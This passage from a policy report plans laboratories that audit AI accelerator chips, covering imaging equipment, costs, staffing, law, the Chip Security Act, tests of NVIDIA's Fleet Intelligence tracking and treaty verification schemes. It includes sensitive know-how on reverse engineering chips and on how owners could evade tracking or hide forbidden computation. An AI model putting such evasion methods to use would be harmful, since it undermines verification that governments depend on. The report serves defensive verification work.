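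A smartcard chip is a few millimetres across. An accelerator laboratory also needs equipment to image a die around a hundred times larger in area, storage for the images, and servers that can run the chip under load.

### Instruments and what they cost

Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment in the millions of dollars but don't itemise it, and instrument makers seldom publish prices. The prices in the table are therefore rough estimates, as are most of the throughput figures.

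| Task | Equipment and purpose | Price | Throughput | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample preparation | Milling and polishing machine, to open the package and thin the silicon | $50,000–300,000 | About a die a day | Yes, as a service |
| | Etching bench with fume extraction, to remove plastic, silicon or single layers | $50,000–200,000 | Minutes to hours per step | Yes, as a service |
| | Ion beam combined with an electron microscope, to remove and image thin layers | $2–5 million | Days for an area under 1 mm² | By the hour |
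| Imaging | Scanning electron microscope, to image cells and wires | $0.3–1.5 million | About 37 hours per mm² at 28 nm | By the hour |
| | Multi-beam electron microscope, for whole dies | $5–15 million | About 100 mm² a day at best | Rarely |
| | Infrared camera or microscope, to check large blocks | $180 to over $1 million | Minutes to hours per die | Yes |
| | X-ray scanner, to check connections in the package | $0.3–2 million | Hours per package | Yes |
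| | Synchrotron, to image a small circuit in three dimensions | Too large to buy | One tiny area a week | Beam time, by application or for a fee |
| Electrical tests | Probe station, to measure signals inside a circuit | $50,000–500,000 | Days per circuit | Sometimes |
| | Side-channel bench, to look for leaking keys | $5,000–200,000 | Hours to weeks per test | Yes, from testing firms |
| | Fault bench, to disturb the chip with voltage pulses or a laser | $5,000–500,000 | Thousands of attempts an hour | Yes, from testing firms |
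| Firmware and protocols | Server with eight accelerators | $300,000–500,000 | Runs continuously | Yes, but without physical access |
| | Debugging tools and bus analysers | $100,000–400,000 | Records traffic as it happens | Often |

A laboratory would need good preparation equipment because the last of the silicon has to come off evenly. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) explains that the electron microscope is very sensitive to the thickness of the surface material, and proposes a way to measure the remaining silicon between rounds of removal. Machines that combine an ion beam with an electron microscope have made it more practical to delayer large areas, because the operator can remove material and image the result in the same place.

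The microscope needs more than one kind of detector. Metal wiring shows up best in backscattered electrons, which bounce back from inside the specimen, while transistor gates show up best in secondary electrons, which the beam knocks out of the surface. Karadağ and colleagues note that the best settings vary between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip. Laboratories that plan to check each other's work therefore can't simply copy settings, and should exchange a practice specimen first.

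Optical instruments are cheaper, but their speed depends on how much detail the laboratory needs. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimates that a conventional laser-scanning microscope would take between several hours and tens of days just to record enough points to cover a whole chip at the scale of its transistors.

Renting an electron microscope makes sense for small areas. If rental costs $200 an hour, imaging one layer of a 5 mm² security circuit at the 28 nm rate would cost about $37,000. Imaging one layer of a whole 814 mm² die would cost about $6 million, which would probably be enough to buy a multi-beam microscope.

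Accreditation rules also limit renting. ENISA requires a smartcard laboratory to have unlimited access to its tools and to own most of them. Its text follows the Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart cards and similar devices* (2020), an earlier document by European certification bodies that adds conditions for using outside facilities. The facility must be independent of the chip's maker, and the certification body must approve its use in advance. If the laboratory uses specialised equipment there, its own evaluator must be present to instruct the operators. The laboratory must also protect the specimen if it stays overnight, as it would during a synchrotron scan lasting several days.

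### How much data one die produces

At 5 nm per pixel, each pixel covers 25 square nanometres, so one layer of an 814 mm² die contains:

814 × 10¹² nm² ÷ 25 nm² ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³ pixels

That is about 33 trillion pixels, or 33 terabytes at one byte each. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing them. Images of all 100 would take up 3.3 petabytes, and those of a package with two such dies would take up 6.5 petabytes. Backup copies and the overlap between neighbouring images would add to this.

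The laboratory could save storage by imaging the upper layers at lower magnification. If 30 layers needed 5 nm pixels and the other 70 needed only 20 nm pixels, the total for one die would fall to 1.1 petabytes. If all 100 layers needed 1 nm pixels, the total would rise to 81 petabytes.

An organisation that can buy the microscopes can afford to store a few petabytes. But copying 3.3 petabytes over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take about a month, so the computers that analyse the images should be in the same building. This also makes the maker's secrets easier to protect. Images of all 100 layers of a 5 mm² security circuit would take up only 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

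### People and training

ENISA expects an evaluator to understand semiconductor physics, chip design and the mathematics of cryptography, and to be able to read circuit diagrams and source code, write test software and use a soldering iron. Few people could do all of this for an accelerator, so a laboratory needs a team of specialists. The training times below are estimates for someone with a relevant degree.

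| Skill | Where such people work now | Time to train |
|---|---|---|
| Sample preparation and microscopy | Failure-analysis departments of chip companies, universities | 1–2 years |
| Image analysis | Universities, AI companies, medical and satellite imaging | 6–12 months |
| Circuit analysis | Chip designers, patent-analysis firms, government agencies | 2–5 years |
| Side-channel and fault testing | Smartcard laboratories | 2–4 years |
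| Firmware and protocol review | Security consultancies, cloud companies, chip companies | 1–3 years |
| Specimen custody and quality control | Accredited laboratories, inspectorates | 6–12 months |

The smartcard laboratories are the obvious place to recruit people for physical testing. PSA Certified (2022), a chip-certification scheme's document on attack methods, lists several of them as authors, including Applus+, Riscure, SGS Brightsight and UL, along with CAICT, a Chinese state research institute. European and Chinese specialists have therefore agreed on a text about how to attack chips, which could help if rival governments wanted to run a laboratory together. For firmware, a laboratory could recruit from consultancies such as IOActive, which has hardware laboratories in Seattle, Madrid and Cheltenham.

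People who can work out what an unknown circuit does are harder to find. Karadağ and colleagues point out that software reverse engineering has many hobbyists and commercial users, while hardware reverse engineering has neither, so almost everyone learns it at a university or inside a specialised organisation. *REVERSIM* (2023), a study of how people do this work, reports interviews with 14 practitioners, who had a median of four years' experience and none more than seven. Two had analysed more than 50 systems each, but half had analysed six or fewer. The sample is small and may not be typical, but a new laboratory could struggle to find experienced team leaders.

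University courses can teach the basics of hardware reverse engineering fairly quickly. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) describes a course with six weeks of theory and then eight weeks of practical work on netlists, after which the students spent two weeks on a realistic task. In *Promoting the Acquisition of Hardware Reverse Engineering Skills* (2021), Wiesen, Becker and colleagues found that students' progress depended partly on working memory and prior knowledge, for example of cryptography. A laboratory could therefore save time by recruiting cryptographers and retraining them. But a course produces beginners, and the Joint Interpretation Library says that an evaluator's knowledge "requires years of relevant experience".

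AI tools already shorten firmware review, and machine-learning models can mark the wires, vias and transistors in microscope images. Karadağ and colleagues found that a model trained on one chip often performs poorly on another, because the materials, shapes and imaging conditions differ. Retraining it usually requires thousands of hand-labelled examples. Researchers have avoided some of this labelling by generating artificial images from layout files, so a chipmaker that hands over its layout would also speed up the image analysis. AI does little to shorten polishing and etching, which are likely to remain among the slowest manual jobs.

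### The building and the specimens

A laboratory that opens chips needs a clean room. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) warns that a single scratch from dust can ruin a specimen. The acids used for etching require fume extraction, waste treatment and staff who know how to handle them safely.

The microscopes need a very steady floor. If each pixel covers 5 nm, a 5 nm vibration shifts the image by a whole pixel. The best site is usually a ground floor with its own foundation slab, away from roads, lifts and large power cables, whose magnetic fields bend the electron beam. The accelerator servers should be in another part of the building because their fans and pumps vibrate. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, and a full rack of newer chips can need more than ten times as much, along with liquid cooling.

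A laboratory that examines competing products must also keep each maker's secrets separate. It should store each maker's files in a separate locked area with its own computers and no internet connection. Staff should work on one maker's chips at a time and wait before moving to a competitor's. Several accelerator companies use TSMC, so the laboratory could keep TSMC's cell library in a separate room, which would save each audit team from negotiating for another copy.

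The laboratory must also be able to prove which chip it examined. On arrival, two people should photograph the chip, record its identifiers and lock it in a sealed container, then log every later transfer. Because the images are the main evidence after delayering, the laboratory should hash each one as soon as the microscope saves it, so that anyone can detect a later change. It should also keep a second chip from the same batch under both parties' seals, as anti-doping laboratories keep a second sample from each athlete. If the parties disagree about a finding, another laboratory can open the second chip. This check works for a change in the masks, which would appear in both chips, but not for tampering with a single chip.

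### Accreditation, publication and money

The general standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. ISO/IEC (2021) adds requirements for laboratories that evaluate security products under the Common Criteria. A companion standard, adopted by the Slovenian standards body (SIST, 2025), covers laboratories that test encryption modules and includes rules on impartiality and confidentiality. These standards would give an accelerator laboratory a sound basis for its procedures, but they were written for other kinds of test, and meeting them would not show that the laboratory can compare a die with its layout.

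The European licensing process could fill that gap. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, a new smartcard laboratory first submits a self-assessment. Experts from the certification body then visit and challenge its staff on different types of attack. Finally, the laboratory completes a pilot evaluation. An accelerator laboratory's pilot could use chips and firmware with planted changes, so that clients know how many of the changes it finds. A licensed laboratory may subcontract work only to another licensed laboratory, and may not do so to make up for skills it lacks.

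A laboratory would need a written guarantee that it can publish, because secrecy is normal in this field. Among the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, 7% of those with industry affiliations and 10% of those with defence funding or affiliations had public tools or data, compared with 19% of the rest. Karadağ and colleagues point out that when a contractor's tools and data are proprietary, a government agency has to trust the contractor's results because it can't check them.

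The contract with a maker should let the laboratory publish which chips and firmware it examined, what access it had, what it found and which requests the maker refused. The maker could ask the laboratory to remove trade secrets but not to change a conclusion. Any delay in publication to allow for repairs should have a fixed limit, and someone other than the maker should settle disputes over what counts as secret.

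The Huawei centre showed that an auditor can criticise the maker that pays for it if someone else controls the auditor's management. But an accelerator laboratory might have only three or four large clients, and losing one could put it out of business. A small levy on all chips would avoid this dependence. If a million accelerators were sold in a year at $30,000 each, a levy of $25 per chip would raise $25 million and add less than 0.1% to the price. A public body could collect the money and choose the audits.

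### Whether the work is legal

The United States, the European Union and China generally allow people to open a chip they have bought and study its layout. They place more limits on firmware analysis and on sharing the results across borders.

In the United States, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 permits copying a chip's layout to analyse or evaluate it. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not in itself an improper way to learn a trade secret. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking the digital locks on firmware, though a temporary exemption covers security research done in good faith. Software licences and confidentiality agreements can add further restrictions.

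American export rules are a problem for a joint laboratory. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, describes the rules on "deemed exports", which restrict giving technology or source code to foreign nationals even inside the United States. Letting a Chinese expert watch an audit in Virginia might therefore require a licence for any technology or source code shown on the screen.

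The EU's 1987 directive on chip layouts also allows copying for analysis. Its 2016 directive on trade secrets lets people take apart and test a product they acquired lawfully, unless a valid contract forbids it. Its software directive is stricter and allows decompiling mainly to make programs work together. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful buyer may also decompile a program to correct errors. It is less clear whether this covers an auditor who is looking for a backdoor but has not yet found an error. Karadağ and colleagues add that even open-source tools for reverse engineering chips could count as dual-use (civilian and military) technology and so need an export permit.

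China's 2001 regulations on chip layouts have a similar exception for analysis and research, and China's Supreme People's Court accepts reverse engineering of products bought on the open market. But rules that took effect in 2021 forbid disclosing vulnerabilities in network products that are not yet public to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If those rules applied to an accelerator, a Chinese laboratory that found a flaw in an American chip could tell the American maker but not a foreign partner laboratory.

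These restrictions would make it risky for two governments to rely on ordinary research exceptions. An agreement would need to authorise the work explicitly, including the export of specimens and images and the exchange of findings.

### Who funds such work now

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* is the closest match among recent funding programmes. Longview expected to award $2–10 million in total for research on chips that could help verify how people use them. The call, now closed, included research on attacks against the security features of leading AI chips such as the H100, especially the checks they run at startup. Longview was particularly interested in hardware flaws that a maker can fix only in the next generation of chips.

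Longview offered to fund dedicated attack teams, closed competitions for vetted experts, or open competitions. It also wanted the results to convince people without technical training. An audit laboratory could learn from all of these. A permanent team can keep a chipmaker's secrets, while an open competition may reveal attack methods the team has not considered.

In its call, Longview recognised that hardware backdoors could be a significant barrier to trust, but it did not prioritise work on detecting them and offered only to consider surveys and position papers on the problem. The money was therefore mainly for testing resistance, and groups that wanted to study conformity or hidden function would have had to find other funding.

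Other programmes are less closely related to auditing AI chips. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), offers £2–3 million for one team to attack security-critical software. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, but the institute plans to fund only a few more projects. NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026) invites proposals for microelectronics research and could in principle support better imaging methods. CNAS recommends that NIST and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, fund work on secure AI chips. These sources could pay for research or a small team, but nobody has publicly offered the steady funding that a large laboratory requires.

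### Three sizes of laboratory

The smallest useful laboratory would review firmware and test protocols. A medium-sized one would also attack chips physically and image selected circuits. The largest, which would need government backing, would try to examine whole leading-edge dies. The figures below are estimates and assume that each employee costs $250,000 a year, including office space and overheads.

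| | Firmware and protocols | Selective imaging | Whole dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 | 40 | 180 |
| Cost to set up | $2 million | $12–20 million | $120–200 million |
| Cost per year | $3–4 million | $11–13 million | $50–60 million |
| First audit of a design | 4–6 months | 6–12 months | 1–2 years, if the methods work |
| Review of a firmware update | 2–6 weeks | 2–6 weeks | 2–6 weeks |

The estimate for the smallest laboratory is based on the review of Caliptra, which took 30 person-days. If reviewing an accelerator's complete firmware took 30 times as much work, ten reviewers would need 90 working days, or a little over four months. Protocol tests could run at the same time. Longview's entire budget would have funded such a laboratory for between a few months and about two and a half years.

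The medium-sized laboratory could test the accelerator's root of trust much as it would a smartcard chip. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) says that testing a new chip from scratch at the highest level should take about three person-months, once the evaluators have analysed it for weaknesses. A product built on a certified chip should take one to three person-months. An accelerator would take longer the first time because the laboratory would have to develop new methods.

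Imaging would take up much of the medium-sized laboratory's schedule. At two microseconds per 5 nm pixel, a microscope would take almost five days to image one layer of a 5 mm² circuit. Three microscopes would need five months to image 100 layers, though the laboratory could finish sooner by using larger pixels for the upper layers.

The largest laboratory can be compared with a published proposal. In *Establish a Government-Wide Trusted Microelectronics Research, Test and Evaluation Laboratory*, Associated Universities, an American nonprofit that manages research facilities, suggests a staff of 100–150, a startup budget of about $40 million and an annual budget of $20–25 million. The midpoints of the staff and annual budget ranges give $180,000 a year per employee. This might cover salaries and ordinary equipment but would leave little for a fleet of multi-beam microscopes, so the table's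 estimate is higher. Associated Universities also wants the laboratory to stop needing direct funding from Congress within five years. The laboratory could then become dependent on the companies it examines, unless the money came from a levy or from government clients.

With four 91-beam microscopes, two microseconds per pixel and 5 nm pixels, the largest laboratory could image 100 layers of an 814 mm² die in about seven months. If only 30 layers needed 5 nm pixels and 20 nm were enough for the rest, the work would take ten weeks. If every layer needed 1 nm pixels, it would take 14 years. Microscopes with more beams could help in the long run. Some machines that draw masks already use about 260,000 beams, but they can't image a chip. Before anyone builds this laboratory, a smaller team should use a few square millimetres of a leading-edge die to find out how fine the pixels need to be and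 whether the layers can be removed cleanly.

What each laboratory could find out also depends on its access to the maker's information.

| Laboratory | Audit question | Purchased chips only | With documentation | With design files and source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and protocols | Conformity | No | Whether the chip behaves as documented | Firmware, but not the circuit |
| | Hidden function | Only what appears in traffic or readable firmware | Also undocumented commands and registers | Firmware, as far as reviewers can tell |
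| | Resistance | Some software attacks | More software attacks | Most known kinds of software attack |
| Selective imaging | Conformity | Differences between specimens | Differences in the security circuits | Selected circuits and firmware |
| | Hidden function | As above, plus a few small circuits | As above, in circuits that matter most | Selected circuits and firmware, as far as reviewers can tell |
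| | Resistance | Software and some physical attacks | More physical attacks | Most known kinds of attack |
| Whole dies | Conformity | Differences anywhere on the die | The same | Whole die, except some look-alike cells and doping |
| | Hidden function | Any circuit that analysts can recover and understand | The same, with less guesswork | Firmware and as much of the circuit as analysts can work through |
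| | Resistance | As for selective imaging | As for selective imaging | As for selective imaging |

Better access can help an audit more than a larger laboratory. A team of 12 with the source code and a reproducible build could establish what the firmware was built from, but a team of 180 without them could not. To find a Trojan in the masks without the design files, analysts at a whole-die laboratory would have to work out the function of a circuit with more than 100 billion transistors.

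A government could therefore start with the smallest laboratory and rent microscope time while it negotiates for design files. If the maker agrees to provide the files for the security circuits, the laboratory can grow to the medium size and check those circuits against their layout. The extra cost of whole-die imaging is hard to justify until the maker also agrees to provide at least a stripped layout of the rest of the chip.

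## How audits could support rules on AI compute

Governments could use chip audits to enforce rules on their own companies or to check agreements with rival states. A state can restrict where its companies ship accelerators, for example, and fine a company that withholds design files. If rival states agree to limit AI computing, neither can compel the other to cooperate, and each will doubt the other's evidence.

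### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would create work for an audit laboratory. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check that exported AI chips have not gone to China or another prohibited destination. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July, the bill was likely to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office.

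*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval this plan required. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote within the week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law.

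Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a detailed version of the bill in June, though later negotiations may have changed it. Under that version, the Commerce Department could accept on-site audits or inventories, location pings, declarations by an approved company that it still controls all its chips, or any other method that gives "significant confidence". These declarations, termed "attestations" in the bill, are statements by the company and need no signature from the chip.

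| Deadline | Task for the Commerce Department |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on suitable methods |
| 270 days | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a method for exported chips |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Study possible improvements and how people might defeat them |
| Up to 2 years after such a study | Require the improvements, if the department chooses |

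A laboratory could contribute most to the two-year study, which would require the department to estimate the cost of tampering with chips, or otherwise defeating the protections, at scale. This is the audit question of resistance, and answering it properly requires physical tests on real chips. The first estimate might arrive a year after exporters had to start using the protections, so the department would be wise to commission the tests earlier.

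Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The criticism is sound, though Rehman has no legal background. Rehman also notes that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement, and that the department may, but need not, keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

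The reporting requirement also became weaker between March and June. The committee's version required the final rule to make companies report any failure to confirm a chip's location, including signs of tampering. Under Huizenga's amendment, the rule "may" include this requirement. Without such reports, the department would not know which chips to send to a laboratory.

### The industry's objection and Foster's account

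The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when technical safeguards came up in private, the reaction of NVIDIA's staff was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

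This is one lawmaker's account of a conversation. Foster said that NVIDIA put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. But pings have already worked on the H100, so the evidence for basic feasibility no longer depends on his account. It is much less certain how well the checks would withstand an owner who tampers with the chip.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, that adding location checks could compromise the systems the chips power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but this overstates the protection. Huizenga's text says that nothing in the section directs the department to require a function that may hinder the chip,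 such as a kill switch, or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. It does not prohibit a maker from adding such a function, or another law from requiring one.

A foreign customer would therefore still have reason to want an audit for hidden functions. Demand for such audits could grow if Foster proposes operating licences in 2027, as planned. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that a chip would need a valid licence to connect. Whoever issued the licences could then keep a customer's chips offline.

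### Who could check Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its accelerators would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The law does not yet require such tracking. Voltgrid News reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. NVIDIA gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

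Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the host computer, called an agent, to send readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. NVIDIA says the agent uses several open-source components and the service checks the GPUs' attestations against reference values. An attestation identifies the chip that signed it but does not show where the chip is, so an auditor would first need to find out how the service determines location. If it relied on the host's internet address, the result would be much weaker evidence of location than a timed ping.

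Voltgrid News also relays a report that the attestation works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. If so, the new requirement would do little about the large stock of H100s and H200s.

A laboratory could test the service without opening a chip. It would need several servers, a few sites and permission from NVIDIA to run blind trials.

| Claim to check | Test | Result that should cause concern |
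|---|---|---|
| The agent reports accurately | Rebuild its open parts and compare them with the installed program; alter reports on a test server | The service accepts an altered report |
| The location is right | Move test GPUs without telling the service's operators | The old location remains on record |
| The inventory is complete | Stop the agent on some GPUs | Nobody investigates the silence |
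| The software sends only what it should | Record its traffic and compare it with a declared list | Undeclared data or an unexplained encrypted message |
| The chip's identity is hard to copy | Test how well its root of trust protects the key | An owner could use the key elsewhere |

If the laboratory secretly moved 60 GPUs and the service noticed every move, the laboratory could be 95% confident that the service misses fewer than one in 20 such moves. It would have to repeat the trial with experts trying to conceal the moves, since smugglers would try to conceal theirs.

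The Bureau of Industry and Security is the natural client, because it would rely on the results. It could appoint a laboratory with no financial ties to NVIDIA or the cloud companies, as it already does for performance tests on chips bound for China. The smallest laboratory described earlier, with 12 staff, could do most of this work, but it would have to hire a specialist firm for the last row of the table. A government whose companies rent out the chips would probably want its own laboratory to repeat the traffic test, because its main concern would be what the software sends to the United States.

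Even with a perfect audit result, chips could still be smuggled through unmonitored channels. NVIDIA said in October that diversion was "insignificant", but Faisal reports that its chief, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling of chips into China at a Senate hearing in December. A chip that never runs the agent is missing from the service's records, and someone would notice only by comparing those records with the factory's sales list. The software also cannot detect customers in China renting chips remotely. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the defence bill would address this separately by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

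### Audits under the White House accord

NVIDIA also faces an outside audit under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that NVIDIA and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

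These audits do not appear to cover the chips themselves. The announced commitments concern how the companies control their own risks, and do not require an auditor to open a chip, rebuild its firmware or test its attestations. An accountancy or security firm with no equipment for inspecting chips could therefore meet the December deadline.

The audits could still produce evidence that a chip laboratory needs but cannot get from a specimen. An auditor of NVIDIA's internal controls could check who can use the key that signs firmware, how many people must approve a change to the masks, and whether the company keeps records of both. The January standards could require such checks, as well as a reproducible build, for companies that design accelerators. As long as the accord is voluntary, though, a company could legally refuse either.

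### Relying on the accelerator's own reports

American export rules would do little to help rival states check each other. The Chip Security Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, so China could not rely on it to learn how American companies use theirs. Researchers have proposed several ways to check both sides.

In the most direct approach, each accelerator reports its own use, and the parties trust the reports after the joint design review and random tests that Scher and Thiergart propose. A more ambitious proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), includes Petrie and Aarne's added security processor, which could enforce a limit on the size of a training run. A tamper-responsive enclosure around the processor would erase its keys if someone broke in. The parties could later change the rules without replacing the chips by signing an update together.

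A laboratory would have to certify several things before anyone could rely on the reports:

- The agreed rules are in the firmware, and the firmware on the chip comes from the reviewed source.
- The circuits match the reviewed design and contain no way around the processor.
- The enclosure reacts to the attacks that a state could attempt.
- Chips drawn at random from working data centres are still intact.

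The main reason to doubt this design is that the owner is a state, which can ruin many specimens while looking for an attack and needs only one that works reliably.

But a large training run takes thousands of chips, so the state would have to repeat the attack thousands of times. If a team needed two working days per chip, altering 10,000 chips would occupy 80 teams for a year. Such a programme would be expensive and hard to hide, and random inspections would have a fair chance of finding altered chips. This argument fails if the attack needs only software, or if a key taken from one chip can be used to sign for others.

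The design also does not cover accelerators already in use. The parties would have to monitor those another way until their owners retired them.

### Making the chips together

Rivals could instead supervise production jointly, an option Harack and colleagues discuss. Experts from both sides would approve the design files, watch the factory make the masks, and track the wafers until the chips were sealed in their packages. Each side would contribute to the chips' secret keys, so neither could copy them alone. A laboratory would certify that the masks match the approved files and open sample chips from every batch.

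Joint production guards against a chipmaker that secretly works for one side. It does not protect the chips once the owner has them, so they would still need tamper-evident packages and later inspections.

Trade secrets are a major obstacle. Inspectors could learn how the factory makes its most advanced chips, which the United States and its allies are trying to keep from China. The MATCH Act, part of the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, so Congress is unlikely to want Chinese engineers to watch those machines at work.

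The parties could avoid much of the problem by jointly making only a small security chip. They could use an old manufacturing process with openly published details, such as the 130-nanometre process that Flashbots found. The chip would be far too slow to train a model, but it could hold keys and sign records. This approach would protect the trade secrets but leave the accelerator outside the trusted system.

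### Checking an accelerator that nobody trusts

If the accelerator is outside the trusted system, other equipment has to check what it does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, includes network taps as one option. A tap copies the data passing through a cable. The verifier could install one on each cable that connects a group of accelerators to the rest of the data centre.

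The tap can hash each block of data, sign the hashes and store them, without sending the data to the verifier. The owner saves the program, the inputs and regular copies of the model. Later the verifier picks a few periods at random, and the owner has to explain the traffic in them. A trusted set of computers in a sealed room repeats that part of the work and compares the results with the stored hashes, and only the answer, match or no match, leaves the room.

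A backdoor in the accelerator would not help the owner fake this result, because the comparison uses traffic recorded outside the chip. The laboratory would instead examine the tap and the computers in the sealed room. It would have to certify that the tap records all traffic, that nobody can alter its hashes, and that it leaks nothing to the other side. Inspectors would have to confirm that the accelerators have no other cables or radio links.

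The device that makes the final decision can be very simple, as Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser showed for nuclear weapons in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a warhead, but its owner does not want to reveal the detailed measurement. Kütt and Glaser built a detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in early home computers. The processor's designers could hardly have planned a backdoor for a treaty inspection decades later. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed all of it and simulated its circuit.

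A 6502 running at a million cycles a second would be 50,000 times too slow for a 400-gigabit network link, even if it could process one byte per cycle, so a tap would need a faster chip to hash the traffic. The vintage processor could only compare a small number of hashes or control a key. But a chip that only computes hashes is still far easier to audit than an accelerator. The parties could also run taps from two suppliers on the same cable and compare their hashes.

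A harder objection is that an owner might do forbidden work inside a group of accelerators without sending unusual traffic. Two runs of the same AI program can also give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. If an audit compares the results and allows for these differences, the owner might hide something in them.

The parties can narrow both gaps. They can keep each group too small to train a large model alone, limit the capacity of its cable, and measure its power use. They can also compare the time a job took with the time it takes in the sealed room, and require software that always adds numbers in the same order, although this makes the software somewhat slower. These measures would not stop small experiments, so the design suits an agreement on large training runs better than a ban on an entire kind of research.

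### Keeping inspectors on site or chips switched off

Inspectors who live near a data centre could watch its doors, repairs and deliveries. They would need a laboratory mostly to check their own equipment, because the data centre's owner might alter a camera, a seal or a power meter. The laboratory would certify samples of each device and examine the seals that inspectors bring back, and it would not need to understand the accelerator to do so.

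The owner will worry about espionage, because inspectors might learn about military work or steal a valuable model, and the state that sent them might ask them to. To limit this risk, the parties can keep inspectors out of the computing halls except when they need to check a device, and the owner can search them and their tools. But inspectors outside the halls cannot tell whether a job is a training run, so they work best alongside taps or reporting functions.

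An agreement could instead require owners to switch chips off, which would be easy to verify. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s use about 125 megawatts when running. A disconnected site uses almost nothing, and the difference shows in its power supply and cooling. The laboratory would only have to certify the power meters and seals, and examine a few samples to confirm that the stored objects are real accelerators.

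However, a state that broke the agreement might reconnect a switched-off site within days, before its rivals could respond. The parties could lengthen this delay by removing the accelerators from their servers and storing them under both sides' seals, perhaps in a third country. A shutdown would also mean that the owner lost all the chips' useful work, such as running medical or business software. States might accept a shutdown in an emergency but would be unlikely to choose one for ordinary limits on training.

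### Six layers and several degrees of readiness

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into the accelerators, and two use separate devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

The flexHEG proposal belongs in the first layer, and joint production strengthens that layer. Network taps and the simple processors that support them belong with the separate devices. Resident inspectors span more than one layer because they guard the devices and may also hear from staff. Switching chips off mostly replaces the checks on their use, though whistleblowers could still reveal a hidden data centre.

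Layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it only 12.5% of the time. But if the accelerator, the tap and the power meter all used the same faulty security chip, one attack could defeat all three. A laboratory that examines equipment for several layers should therefore report any chips and software they share, and the parties should not let one laboratory certify every layer.

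Ansari rates hardware mechanisms from deployable now to speculative, and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, including measuring computation on the chip, are among the least mature. This is a strong reason not to wait for a perfect accelerator. Inspectors, seals and power meters already exist, although nobody has tested them for this purpose against a state. Network taps are sold commercially, but a treaty version that both sides trust still needs development and attack testing. A flexHEG accelerator would take longer, because a chipmaker has to build flexHEG into a new generation of chips.

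### One device in one data centre

A hypothetical agreement can show how a laboratory's findings would reach the people who act on them. States A and B agree not to train models above a certain size. B declares a data centre with 20,000 accelerators in 200 groups of 100, and each group has a network tap on its external cable. Each tap contains one small security chip, made on an old manufacturing process from a design both sides have reviewed.

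The factory makes 300 taps under joint supervision. A random draw sends 40 to A's laboratory and 40 to B's. Another 20 are stored under both sides' seals, and inspectors install the remaining 200.

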